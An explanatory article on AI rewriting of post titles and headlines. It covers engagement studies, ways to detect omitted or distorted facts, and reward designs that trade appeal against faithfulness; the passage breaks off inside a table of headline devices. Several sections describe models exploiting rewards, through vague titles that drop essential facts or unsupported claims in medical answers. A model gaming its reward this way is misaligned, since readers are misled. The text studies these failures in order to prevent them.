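*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample than the scattered examples. It covers 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. A program called EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it.

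To avoid comparing popular authors with obscure ones, the team compared each post with others by the same person. This left 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors who had posted at least twice. When a post's AI score was 0.1 higher, it differed from the author's other posts as follows:

| Feature | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Reactions and comments | +1.5% |
| Length in words | +3.0% |
| Chance of a request to comment | +3.1% |
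| Chance of a request to follow | +5.0% |
| Chance of a link | −11.9% |

These changes are relative too. About 23% of the posts had a link, so an 11.9% fall lowers that share to roughly 20%. Only 3.1% asked for comments, so a 3.1% increase raises that share only to about 3.2%. The median post in the full collection had 76 reactions and comments, so a 1.5% increase would add about one.

The AI-assisted wording itself seems to have had little effect on engagement. After the team controlled for length, links, requests and several other features, almost no association between AI and total engagement remained. Length explained about 60% of the original association and the lack of links 34%. Requests such as "Comment 'TRUST' and I'll send it to you" explained less than 5% because they were rare, although posts that asked for comments received many more comments.

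Wu and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They had no source texts to compare with the posts, and many posts, such as advice on hiring, would have had no source. Fewer links could make claims harder to check, but a link may lead only to a sales page. Longer posts have more room for both facts and padding. If anything, the results are a reason not to apply findings about titles to whole posts, since a model that writes for LinkedIn gains engagement by adding text and doesn't have to cut a detail to fit in a catchy phrase.

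The study can't show that AI caused the extra engagement either. People may turn to AI for the posts they care about most, and those posts might have done well anyway. The detector also mistakenly put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release in its highest category for AI writing.

People in this study may have responded to the reactions their posts received, although nobody tuned a model on those reactions. Among people who posted at least four times, those whose AI scores rose noticeably between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those whose scores fell lost 6.4%. People who see such gains have a reason to keep using AI and to keep the versions that do well. This selection could favour catchy but inaccurate posts even if no company trained a model on likes.

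## How can a lost or altered detail be detected?

Most automatic faithfulness checks take each claim in the rewrite and look for support in the source text. They miss omissions, such as the transport card dropped from the Kansai title. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to inspect.

Measuring what share of a text's claims a trusted source supports can miss a lost detail. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then remove the most important piece of information from each answer. For example, the altered answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to no longer named the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, the average share of supported claims was 82.6%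 before the removal and 82.8% after it. When GPT-4o made the key fact false instead, the average fell to 76.6%.

### The direction of entailment

One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) gives the example that "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up". The reverse doesn't hold, because nobody could infer the shirt. If $F(T)$ stands for the facts that a text $T$ expresses, then

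$$T_1 \text{ entails } T_2 \quad \text{when} \quad F(T_2) \subseteq F(T_1)$$

So a precise text entails vaguer versions of itself, and a check that the source entails the rewrite will pass them. The lost detail shows up only in the reverse check, which tests whether the rewrite entails the source. For the invented title "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 may contain almonds", the two checks give opposite results:

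| Rewrite | Source entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails source? |
|---|---|---|
| "Oat milk from lot 2217 may contain almonds" (omission) | Yes | No |
| "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 may contain an allergen" (generalisation) | Yes | No |
| "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 is full of almonds" (exaggeration) | No | Yes |
| "Almonds in Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 put child in hospital" (fabrication) | No | Yes |

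The reverse check allows additions, so a title needs both checks. Allowing additions is useful in some tasks, though. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses the reverse check to grade a model's answers to questions, where extra detail does no harm as long as the answer entails the correct one.

Programs for natural language inference (NLI) estimate the probability that one text entails another. For claims rewritten from conversations, Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, run such a program in both directions and take the lower result:

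$$e = \min\{\,p(s \Rightarrow r),\; p(r \Rightarrow s)\,\}$$

Here $s$ is the source, which in their case includes the preceding conversation, and $r$ is the rewrite. A vague rewrite might get 0.95 in the first direction and 0.10 in the second, so it would score 0.10. Shu, Luo and colleagues used the same idea in *RewriteLM* (2023), rejecting rewrites that scored below 0.7 in either direction. In their collection of human rewrites, the texts shortened by about a fifth averaged 1, the maximum, in both directions, so either the cuts removed only spare words or the program missed some losses.

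Titles are harder to check because many are commands or questions, which are neither true nor false. "Avoid these pitfalls for your Kansai trip" has to be restated as a claim, perhaps "This post describes pitfalls of a Kansai trip", before anyone can check it. An NLI program will score the original wording anyway, but it isn't clear what the score means.

### Detectors for misleading headlines

Researchers who try to detect misleading headlines have mostly checked whether the article supports the headline. In *Why is this misleading?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 6,270 machine-written headlines. Three journalism graduates compared each one with its article and found 1,934 unsupported. The team trained a detector on general examples of whether one text follows from another, then on these headlines with short explanations of the errors. It classified 84.5% of the test headlines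 correctly but caught only 67.2% of the misleading ones.

One of the headlines was "SpaceX delays launch of Starlink satellites", but the article was about a delay to Starlink's IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. The human judges accepted the headline, while the detector rejected it because "IPO" was missing. The omission was detectable because it made the headline false. "SpaceX delays Starlink plan" would have been vague but true, so the detector would have had no reason to reject it.

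More recent work measures support and coverage separately. In *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, Yang, Lian and Ao (2025) studied systems that adapt headlines to what a reader has clicked on before, a form of engagement tuning. They estimated support with FactCC, a program trained to recognise unsupported text, and coverage by word overlap with human-written headlines. Earlier personalised systems scored 50 to 53 for support, while BART, a general text-writing model without personalisation, scored 86.7. But three other systems without personalisation scored only 53 to 65, so weaker models probably explain much of the gap. The personalised system that Yang, Lian and Ao built on BART scored 89.3.

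Their example is an article about the golfer Justin Rose, who had equalled a record set by Tiger Woods. One of the earlier systems wrote a headline about "Tiger Woods first round score" for a reader who had clicked on stories about Woods. The article does mention Woods's score, so the headline could easily pass a check that the article supports it, even though it omits Rose, the article's subject.

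### The share of facts retained

A reverse check can't compare a headline with a whole article, since no headline entails everything in the article. The usual solution is to split the source into short facts and look for each one in the rewrite. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) divide the number of relevant facts that the text covers by the total number of relevant facts. For titles, it helps to add partial credit and weights:

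$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The score $s_i$ is 1 if the rewrite keeps fact $i$, 0.5 if it generalises the fact and 0 if it loses it. The weight $w_i$ is the fact's importance. The transport-card title from *RedOne 2.0* contains four facts:

| Fact in the source title | Base model | RedOne 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The transport card | 1 | 0 |
| The risk of buying the wrong one | 0.5 ("these mistakes") | 0.5 ("these pitfalls") |
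| Osaka and Kyoto | 0.5 (Japan) | 0.5 (Kansai) |
| The writer's own experience | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

With equal weights, the base model's title retains 50% and the tuned model's 25%. If the card counts three times as much as each other fact, the scores become 4/6 (67%) and 1/6 (17%), and the gap doubles to 50 percentage points. The scores depend heavily on the weights, though. Giving the triple weight to Osaka and Kyoto instead would produce 50% and 33%, which would make the loss of the card look fairly minor.

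Two careful scorers could also disagree about the table. One might give "Japan" 0, because readers can no longer tell which cities the advice covers, and "Kansai" 1, because a trip there usually means Osaka and Kyoto. Both titles would then score 1.5 out of 4, although only one mentions a card. With the triple weight on the card, the same scorer would give 58% to the title that mentions it and 25% to the other. So marking the essential fact makes the comparison less dependent on the half points.

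People disagree about which details have been lost. For *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had annotators with linguistics training mark what was missing after GPT-4 simplified 104 medical abstracts. Pairs of annotators agreed moderately on which source sentences had lost information (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they seldom marked exactly the same words. Of the 1,000 losses they recorded, 74% were details that had become too vague and 26% were deletions. GPT-4 had not been tuned for clicks in this task, but if titles lose details in similar ways, most losses would be hard to score as simply "kept" or "lost".

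Automatic scoring is even harder. Karkehabadi and colleagues took 80 meeting summaries and removed one fact from each, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision. They measured how often a check rates an incomplete summary as more suspect than a complete one. Guessing would score 0.5. A natural language inference (NLI) program that tested whether the summary entailed the fact scored 0.640, so even a check that runs in the right direction, from summary to fact, may be weak.

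Their own method changes the source instead. It might replace "nearly three quarters of primary schools" with "nearly two thirds", then measure how much less probable a language model finds the unchanged summary:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

$X$ is the original source, $X'$ is the altered one, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words in summary $S$. Altering the source should make a summary that mentions three quarters less probable but hardly affect one that omits the figure. Averaged over several replacements, this method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four models. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. After a correction for this, a simpler version with one replacement per fact scored 0.591 to 0.624, no better than the NLI program.

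### Names, numbers and overall similarity

A much cheaper measure looks only at names and numbers:

$$N = \frac{\text{source names and numbers that the rewrite keeps}}{\text{all names and numbers in the source}}$$

Checking how many of the original's names and numbers survive works fairly well for the wedding title, which contains "Beijing" and "17". RedOne 2.0's title kept the number and scores 50%, while the base model's title kept neither and scores 0. The check is useless for the transport-card title. Both rewrites replaced its only names, Osaka and Kyoto, so both score 0 whether or not they mention the card.

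Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In the test on meeting summaries, it scored 0.512, barely better than guessing, and counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary scored 0.609. Trained detectors can make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues' detector rejected a headline for saying "till March 31" when the article said "March end".

Another common approach converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the two lists are. Adeola tested this on 8,327 passages. Each had a near copy with one false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. A standard embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The test was severe because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Still, special training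 only reduced the failures to about 71%. A title rewriter is meant to change the wording, so a low similarity score is a poor indicator of whether the facts survived.

### Question answering and model judges

Question answering can cope better with new wording. A program writes $n$ questions about the source, answers them from the source and then from the rewrite, and compares the answers:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(a_i, b_i)$$

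Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two answers to question $i$, and $m$ is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. If the question is what the Osaka and Kyoto post warns about, a reader of the base model's title could answer "mistakes with transport cards", but a reader of the tuned model's title could only answer "pitfalls". An editor can also use the unanswered questions to see what is missing.

The question "Did the writer buy the wrong card?" gives away its answer, so a model might say yes without finding any evidence in the rewrite. Trienes and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a question introduce nothing that a reader of the simplified text wouldn't already know. Even then, if no question asks about the card, its loss won't affect the score.

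A model judge is a language model that reads both texts and rates the rewrite according to written instructions, called a rubric. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses one for rewrites meant to remove bias from Wikipedia sentences. The judge rates factual preservation from 1, if the rewrite removes, contradicts or invents key content, to 5, if it keeps all the relevant facts. It rates the removal of bias separately, and under the rubric it can't count the bias as fixed if the rewrite removed it by dropping essential facts. A rubric for titles could likewise rate liveliness separately and give no credit for liveliness gained by dropping essential facts.

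Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of listing what an answer covers and what it omits from a set of background texts. People checked the results for 50 answers:

| Method | Fully correct results |
|---|---|
| Entailment between individual facts | 48% |
| Question answering | 66% |
| Model judge that reads everything at once | 88% |

The entailment method did worst, probably because it compares facts without their surrounding text. The judge's results depended much more on the choice of language model than the question-answering results did. The judge also sometimes failed to match equivalent statements in long texts when the wording differed.

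Judges did far worse in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compared them with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and more detailed rubrics didn't improve their rankings of the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Many of the judges' false alarms were about omissions that weren't clinically essential.

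Much of this is probably because Dejl's judge could compare an answer with the background texts, while the medical judges had no source text and had to decide for themselves what a chatbot's answer should contain. A judge of rewritten titles does have a source text, so it should find it relatively easy to notice that the card is gone, but harder to decide whether that matters.

### Clickbait and informativeness scores

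Clickbait detectors usually read only the headline. Michaluk and colleagues combined embeddings with 15 simple features, including word count, superlatives and readability. They report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged headlines that really are clickbait) with recall $C$ (the share of clickbait that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

Their detector scored 0.91, compared with 0.84 for Gemini-3 Flash prompted with a few examples. It agrees well with human labels, but those labels concern style, not lost facts. The team found that numerals, among other cues, help identify clickbait, so a detector might even penalise the wedding title for keeping the number of lawns.

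The features that are meant to measure informativeness have similar limits. One is the share of very common words:

$$\text{common-word ratio} = \frac{\text{common words such as "the" and "for"}}{\text{all words}}$$

With a typical English list of such words, the original transport-card title scores about 38%, the tuned model's rewrite 50% and the base model's rewrite 30%. The ratio correctly ranks the tuned model's title as less informative than the original, but it also ranks the base model's title as more informative, even though the base model dropped the two cities and the writer's experience. A measure has to compare the rewrite with its source to find a loss.

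### Marking the essential facts beforehand

Full retention is the wrong target for a headline. If an article contains 40 facts, a headline with the three most important ones retains 7.5%, while one with four trivial ones retains 10%. Adeola's embedding model has this problem because its training taught it to treat any missing fact as a fault. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 before the training to 0.02 after it.

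A better target is to keep every essential fact, which requires someone to mark those facts. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label the facts in the background documents as "vital" or "okay". For questions with a single correct answer, removing the key information lowered the share of vital facts retained from 52.4% to 27.5%, while the share of all facts retained fell only from 27.7% to 19.1%. The difference was smaller for open requests, such as a person's biography, where it is less clear which facts are vital.

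The labels have to be strict, though. When the team flagged every answer that lacked at least one vital fact, they caught 68% of the damaged answers but also flagged 54% of the intact ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by relevance and salience instead of sorting them into groups, but someone still has to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to choose them and suggest that the choice may depend on users' preferences and the topic.

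The person who wrote a post is well placed to mark the facts its title should keep. It would help to imagine a particular reader, as the annotators for *InfoLossQA* did with a patient who could benefit from understanding the study. A traveller about to buy a card needs to know that the post is about cards for Osaka and Kyoto, but could do without the hard-learned lesson. It is best to mark the facts before anyone sees a rewrite, because a lively title may tempt people to decide that a missing detail wasn't so important.

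Marking facts by hand isn't practical for millions of posts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) train a program to automate a similar task for hospital records. It learns which sentences clinicians included in summaries they wrote before language models were in wide use, then flags similar sentences that a model's summary leaves out. A publisher could try this with its own old headlines if editors wrote them to inform readers. Upworthy's headlines often left out the most interesting fact, so a program trained on them would learn not to flag that omission.

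## How can training reward lively wording without losing facts?

Besides checking finished titles, a program that scores faithfulness can supply part of the reward during training, so that a model gains little or nothing from a title that attracts readers by misstating the source text. The Upworthy study reduced clickbait without scoring faithfulness, by giving the model explanations of why headlines win.

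There are four main ways to combine the two scores, and they can rank the same titles differently. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that a model has written two titles for one post:

| | Faithfulness | Predicted appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Title A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Title B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

### Adding the two scores

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

$$R = w\,E + (1-w)\,F$$

Here $E$ is appeal, $F$ is faithfulness and $w$ is the weight on appeal. With $w = 0.7$, title B scores 0.75 and title A scores 0.65. Title A scores higher if $w$ is below 0.6.

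Choosing one weight for every post is hard because the break-even point differs from pair to pair. If B's appeal were only 0.7, A would win at any weight below 0.75. A weight of 0.7 would therefore stop the mildly attractive distortion but reward the very attractive one, which more people would click on.

Headline researchers were already balancing two aims in 2019, although neither was faithfulness. Xu and colleagues had to stop their model from writing high-scoring gibberish, so they combined the reward for catchiness with imitation of existing headlines. The mix varied from one training example to the next:

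$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss that training minimises, and $\alpha$ is the scorer's rating of the existing headline. Training mostly teaches the model to imitate that headline if it is already catchy, and to increase the reward if it is dull.

Human judges called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational, compared with 51.8% for a fixed mix and 42.6% for an ordinary summarisation program. The judges also rated fluency, which hardly changed, but they did not rate faithfulness. One headline put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of an unchanged report that a Nikon camera produced black spots in photos. Another, "What you should know about smart watches!", left out the news that smart watches would start to have smartphone features, which the summarisation program had included.

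Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, put both aims into the reward:

$$r = \text{ROUGE-L} + \text{predicted popularity}$$

ROUGE-L measures how much of its wording a headline shares with the one the journalist wrote. ROUGE-L and predicted popularity count equally in the reward, with a weight of 0.5. Only the owners of a news site know its click-through rates, so the team measured popularity by the number of comments on Daily Mail articles. Their program predicted whether a headline would reach the median number of comments and was right about 65% of the time.

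In 236 of 374 choices (63%), people preferred these headlines to those of a similar system without the popularity signal. The paper's abstract gives 71% because 236 is 71% more than the other system's 138. People judged almost the same number of headlines from each system relevant to a summary of the article, 77 against 74, and the overlap with journalists' headlines fell only from 30.3 to 29.5.

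Faithfulness barely fell by these measures, but leaving out a name would hardly affect either of them. For an article about provocative designs, the journalist's headline mentioned Rihanna and Madonna, and the other system's mentioned Madonna's handbag. The headline from the system trained for popularity began "The worst offenders in the luggage?" and mentioned neither singer.

The weighted sum is still in use. At Baidu, Chen and colleagues scored each headline with

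$$U = r_{\text{click}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{length}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{novelty}}$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. The quality term is 1 if a checking program finds the headline safe and consistent with its source, and a penalty otherwise. The whole system, which also chooses among several headlines for each reader, raised the click-through rate by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%.

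The team calls the quality check a hard constraint, but its penalty is added to the other scores, so a high click score can offset it. But because the team also caps the click score, a penalty larger than the most the other terms could add together would rule out unsupported headlines.

### Rewarding appeal only above a threshold

A gate makes the reward for appeal conditional on faithfulness:

$$R = \begin{cases} E & \text{if } F \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

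With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.8, title A scores 0.5 and title B scores 0. B would score 0 even if its appeal were perfect. But a gate alone doesn't reward the model for raising a title's faithfulness from 0.4 to 0.7, since the title scores 0 either way. It therefore helps to add a separate reward for faithfulness.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, did both in a system that answers medical questions. The model searches guidelines and research papers, then gives an answer and a list of supporting claims, each of which should cite a document. In the reward, correct answers take the place that clicks would have for a title:

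$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + \text{smaller terms}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A checking program estimates how likely it is that the cited documents support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these scores. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5 and a correct answer earns nothing. An average alone could let three well-supported claims make up for a false one. The smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones.

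| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support from a cited document |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward without faithfulness | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness reward, no gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Faithfulness reward and gate | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Training without the faithfulness terms improved the answers but made their supporting claims worse. In one example, the model recommended a suitable diabetes drug but wrote that the drug had cut major heart problems by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular disease alone.

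The gate removed most of the unsupported claims that the faithfulness reward had left. A model other than the training checker counted these claims, so the improvement is probably not due only to the checker's quirks. Physicians examined a sample of 300 and found a similar gap between the systems with and without faithfulness training.

The gate didn't reduce accuracy here, but it might well reduce clicks. Relying on the documents helps the model answer medical questions correctly because the answer is usually in them. But a faithful title may be less attractive than an unfaithful one, as title A is, and then the gate must reduce engagement somewhat.

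### What a gate costs when the checker is wrong

In a small test at the chosen threshold, 87.5% of the claims that the medical checker flagged were unsupported, and it caught 84.2% of all the unsupported claims. False alarms could be a bigger problem for a title service if most titles are already faithful. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 titles are unfaithful, and a checker catches 84% of them but also rejects 5% of the faithful ones. It would stop 42 unfaithful titles, miss eight and reject about 48 faithful ones, so more than half of the titles it rejected would be faithful.

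Ahmed, Qin and Huang (*Summarize, Judge, Refine*, 2026) faced this problem with a system at Meta that detects misleading ads. They mainly measured how well it recognised legitimate ads, because a false alarm would block one.

If the checker often rejects accurate paraphrases during training, the model will learn to copy the source's wording instead of writing lively text. False alarms can also push the model towards titles that say less, because each added claim is another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each claim, and its errors are independent, it will reject 5% of accurate titles with one claim and about 19% of those with four.

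When the checker misses an error, the unfaithful title gets its full reward for appeal, so training makes that kind of error more common. A gate that works well on the model's early titles may therefore let more errors through later.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing the weight, a team can choose the level of faithfulness it wants and let training find the weight. The aim is then to maximise average appeal while keeping average faithfulness at or above $\tau$. The model trains on the reward

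$$R = E + \lambda\,(F - \tau)$$

and after each batch of titles the multiplier $\lambda$ changes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar F)\}$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average faithfulness of the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. $\lambda$ rises when the titles are not faithful enough, so that faithfulness counts for more, and falls when they are more faithful than necessary, so that training can favor appeal again.

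Title B scores higher than A while $\lambda$ is below two-thirds, and A scores higher above that. But with $\tau$ at 0.8, the best solution isn't to write titles like A every time. A model that writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time has an average faithfulness of exactly 0.8:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.4 = 0.8$$

Its average appeal is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for A alone. It satisfies the constraint even though one title in three is badly unfaithful. A platform that wants every title to be faithful would do better with a gate or a limit on the share of titles that fail.

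In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) aim to train a model to write Baidu ads that maximise the share of displays leading to a click and then a purchase or other conversion, while keeping quality and variety above minimum levels. They found this constrained problem hard to solve directly at scale, so they combined conversions, quality and variety into a single reward. A high predicted conversion rate could therefore make up for quality or variety below the minimum. In live use, the system raised the share of displays leading to a conversion by 9.19% relative to Baidu's existing system.

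The quality part of the reward penalises factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims. Rewarding conversions instead of clicks probably helps too. Someone who clicks on an ad that misleads them about the product is likely to leave without buying it, so the ad earns less reward. This protection is weaker for a news headline or a holiday tip, where the reader has nothing to buy.

### Choosing among drafts that pass

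The fourth design leaves the writing model alone and selects from its output. The model writes several drafts, a checker discards those below the threshold, and the most appealing remaining draft wins:

$$y^* = \underset{i\,:\,F(y_i)\,\ge\,\tau}{\arg\max}\; E(y_i)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, this chooses title A. If every draft fails, the service can keep the source title. Researchers call this way of filtering drafts rejection sampling, or best-of-$n$ when the only test is a high score. The selected drafts can also become training examples. Before starting reinforcement learning, Chen, Zhang and Cai filtered 50,000 example solutions using criteria that included correct answers and supported claims, then trained their medical model to imitate the 38,000 that passed.

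*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbourhoods, used selection for its email subject lines. Nextdoor emails people individual posts that might interest them, and the subject line used to be the first few words of the post. In the new system, ChatGPT writes an alternative, and a reward model chooses between the two. The team trained the reward model on about 50,000 past comparisons, and it picked the line with more clicks 67% of the time.

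| Subject line | Visits to Nextdoor, compared with using the post's first words |
|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT from scratch | −6.5% |
| Extracted from the post by ChatGPT | −2.8% |
| Reward model's choice of extract or first words | +1% |

To limit invented content, Zeng and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without further editing. They also always kept the post's opening words available as the alternative. But they don't report how often false details still appeared, and the reward model scored text on clicks rather than accuracy.

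Extraction also brought more visits than writing from scratch. The team thinks people disliked lines that sounded like marketing, so staying close to the source text can sometimes help engagement.

Choosing the best of five drafts raised the predicted score 42% above that of a single draft, but a live test found no clear benefit over choosing between two. The team suggests that a technical difference in the test may have added noise. The gain in predicted score from the extra drafts may also have come mostly from errors in the reward model.

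Copying the source makes invention unlikely, but it does little to prevent omission. For one post, the copied version was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which stops before mentioning chickens. It got nearly twice the click-through rate of ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" In another example, the reward model scored a health alert's urgent-sounding opening higher than a line that gave the alert's main content.

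### Training against false headlines

Training can also teach faithfulness without a reward. Yang and colleagues, whose personalised system avoided the confusion between Justin Rose and Tiger Woods, ended its training with true and false headlines for the same articles. They chose headlines with high scores for factual accuracy as the true ones, then inserted errors to make the false ones. This stage minimised

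$$-\log P(y^+) - \log\big(1 - P(y^-)\big)$$

averaged over about 6,300 examples. $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a headline, $y^+$ is the true headline and $y^-$ is the false one. Researchers call this contrastive training.

Most of the finished system's advantage in factual support over earlier personalised systems came from BART, the model it started from. It also lacked most of their personalisation, which the team measured by comparing each headline with the most similar one the reader had clicked on before. The finished system scored 17.3, barely above BART's 17.1, while the earlier systems scored 20.0 to 22.7.

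The lower score isn't necessarily bad, because a headline can raise its similarity score by mentioning a reader's favourite golfer in a story about somebody else. The new system's headline for the golf article named Rose, Woods's record, the score of 65 and Pebble Beach, and seems both faithful and interesting. But the team tested the system only on existing data, so its effect on clicks is unknown.

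*CAP-LLM* (2025) uses a similar method for personalised headlines. It treats parts of a headline that agree with the article as good examples, and parts that contradict it or add to it as bad ones. In both systems the bad examples contain false or unsupported material, so a headline that only leaves out the main fact wouldn't count as one. It would be easy to add such examples by deleting or generalising essential details.

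### When saying less scores well

The other designs have the same weakness if their faithfulness score only measures support. Suppose a third invented title, C, is as vague as the transport-card rewrite. Its appeal is 0.7, and its support is 1.0 because it contains no unsupported claim, but it keeps only a quarter of the essential facts.

One remedy is to define faithfulness as the lower of two scores, one for support and one for the share of essential facts that the title keeps. C's faithfulness then falls from 1.0 to 0.25. If A and B keep their original scores, the designs produce these results:

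| Design | Faithfulness measures support only | Faithfulness also measures retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on appeal | C | B |
| Gate at 0.8 | C | A |
| Self-adjusting weight, average of 0.8 | C two-thirds of the time, otherwise B | A two-thirds of the time, otherwise B |
| Best draft that passes at 0.8 | C | A |

If the score doesn't count omissions, C ranks above A in every design. A stricter gate wouldn't help, because C has perfect support. Measuring retained facts rules out C in every design, but the weighted sum still ranks B first because it gives appeal too much weight.

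Some instructions for headline models explicitly allow this kind of omission. The prompt in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) specifies an Upworthy-style headline that is faithful to the article and invents nothing. If the chosen strategy is curiosity, it also includes an instruction to "withhold a key detail" without misleading the reader. "Check your fridge for Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217" arguably satisfies that prompt, but it omits the almonds, which someone with a nut allergy needs to know about.

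Not every missing detail should reduce the reward, though. *The Style-Content Duality of Attractiveness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares two headlines about foam on an Indian beach. One said that foam had covered a beach in Chennai for four days, and the headline got 387 views. The other left out the city and the duration but reported that children were playing in poisonous foam, and it got more than 1,000 views. Most readers would probably consider the poison more important than the missing details. A reward for retaining every detail could favour the less useful headline, so the reward has to prioritise the essential facts.

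The medical system gives some reason for optimism. Its reward penalised an empty list of claims but had no term for covering all the important evidence. Even so, the system scored 82.6 for agreement with physicians' lists of the claims an answer should include, compared with 58.7 for the version trained without the faithfulness terms. Its sentences also contained slightly more medical terms, averaging 2.3 against 2.1, so they hadn't become vaguer.

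But when the team doubled the weight on faithfulness, the model began to hedge, and its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%. They also acknowledge that the checker may miss omitted caveats. The medical model needed the evidence to find the right answer, whereas a title can attract clicks without mentioning the transport card.

Another possible safeguard is to reward small changes. *R^3* (2026) describes a model that edits advertisements to comply with a platform's rules. When rewarded only for compliance, the model changed far more than necessary. Adding a reward for minimal edits reduced the unnecessary changes. In a three-day live test, advertisers accepted its edits 21% more often than those of a model trained only by imitation.

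Baidu's headline reward can favor deleting facts. Its novelty term is the number of character changes between the new and original titles, divided by the length of the longer one. Deleting "from lot 2217" from "Larkmoor oat milk from lot 2217 may contain almonds" removes 14 of 51 characters, counting one space. That would earn 0.27 for novelty, although owners need the lot number to identify the carton. Reversing the term would discourage this deletion, but it would also discourage replacing "potentially allergenic constituents" with "almonds", because both versions count changed characters without distinguishing essential facts from spare words.

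Penalising individual words doesn't solve the problem either. In *RELATE*, Wang and colleagues assign some penalties to the exact word responsible, such as a banned term. A missing fact leaves no word to penalise, so the reward has to be based on the whole title.

Ahmed and colleagues offer a promising way to do that. In their system, one model summarises an advertisement and the web page it links to. A second model sees only the summaries and decides whether the ad is misleading. The first model's reward is

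$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the second model decides correctly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A summary whose statements are all true can still receive no reward if it omits the detail the second model needs. The team introduced this training because general-purpose summaries tended to leave out such details.

Their system doesn't write titles, but a title rewriter could be trained with a similar reward. A second model would read only the new title and answer a question that matters to the intended reader, such as what kind of purchase the post warns about. The rewriter would be rewarded for an appealing title only if that answer matched one based on the source text. "Avoid these pitfalls for your Kansai trip" would fail because nobody could tell from it that the post is about transport cards. Someone would still have to choose the right question before training.

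## What can be done while the text is written and before it is published?

Most people who use a title rewriter can't retrain the model behind it, but they may be able to steer it as it writes, and they can check the title before publishing it.

### Steering the model one word at a time

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. Guided decoding adjusts those probabilities with scores from other models, without changing the writing model. In March 2026, Aperstein and colleagues described a guided decoding system for headlines, based on the FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) framework.

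They started from a list of ten devices that headline writers use, each with an acceptable use and a clickbait use:

| Device | Acceptable use | Clickbait use |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Tells part of the story but keeps the core claim | Withholds essential facts to force a click |
| Emphasis | Matches the real significance of the event | Overstates its importance or certainty |
| Emotion | Brings out feelings that the content implies | Stirs up fear, outrage or excitement beyond what the facts justify |
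| Focus | Leads with the most newsworthy element, in context | Leads with a dramatic or marginal one |
| Lists and comparisons | Organise the key information | Make something seem exceptional |
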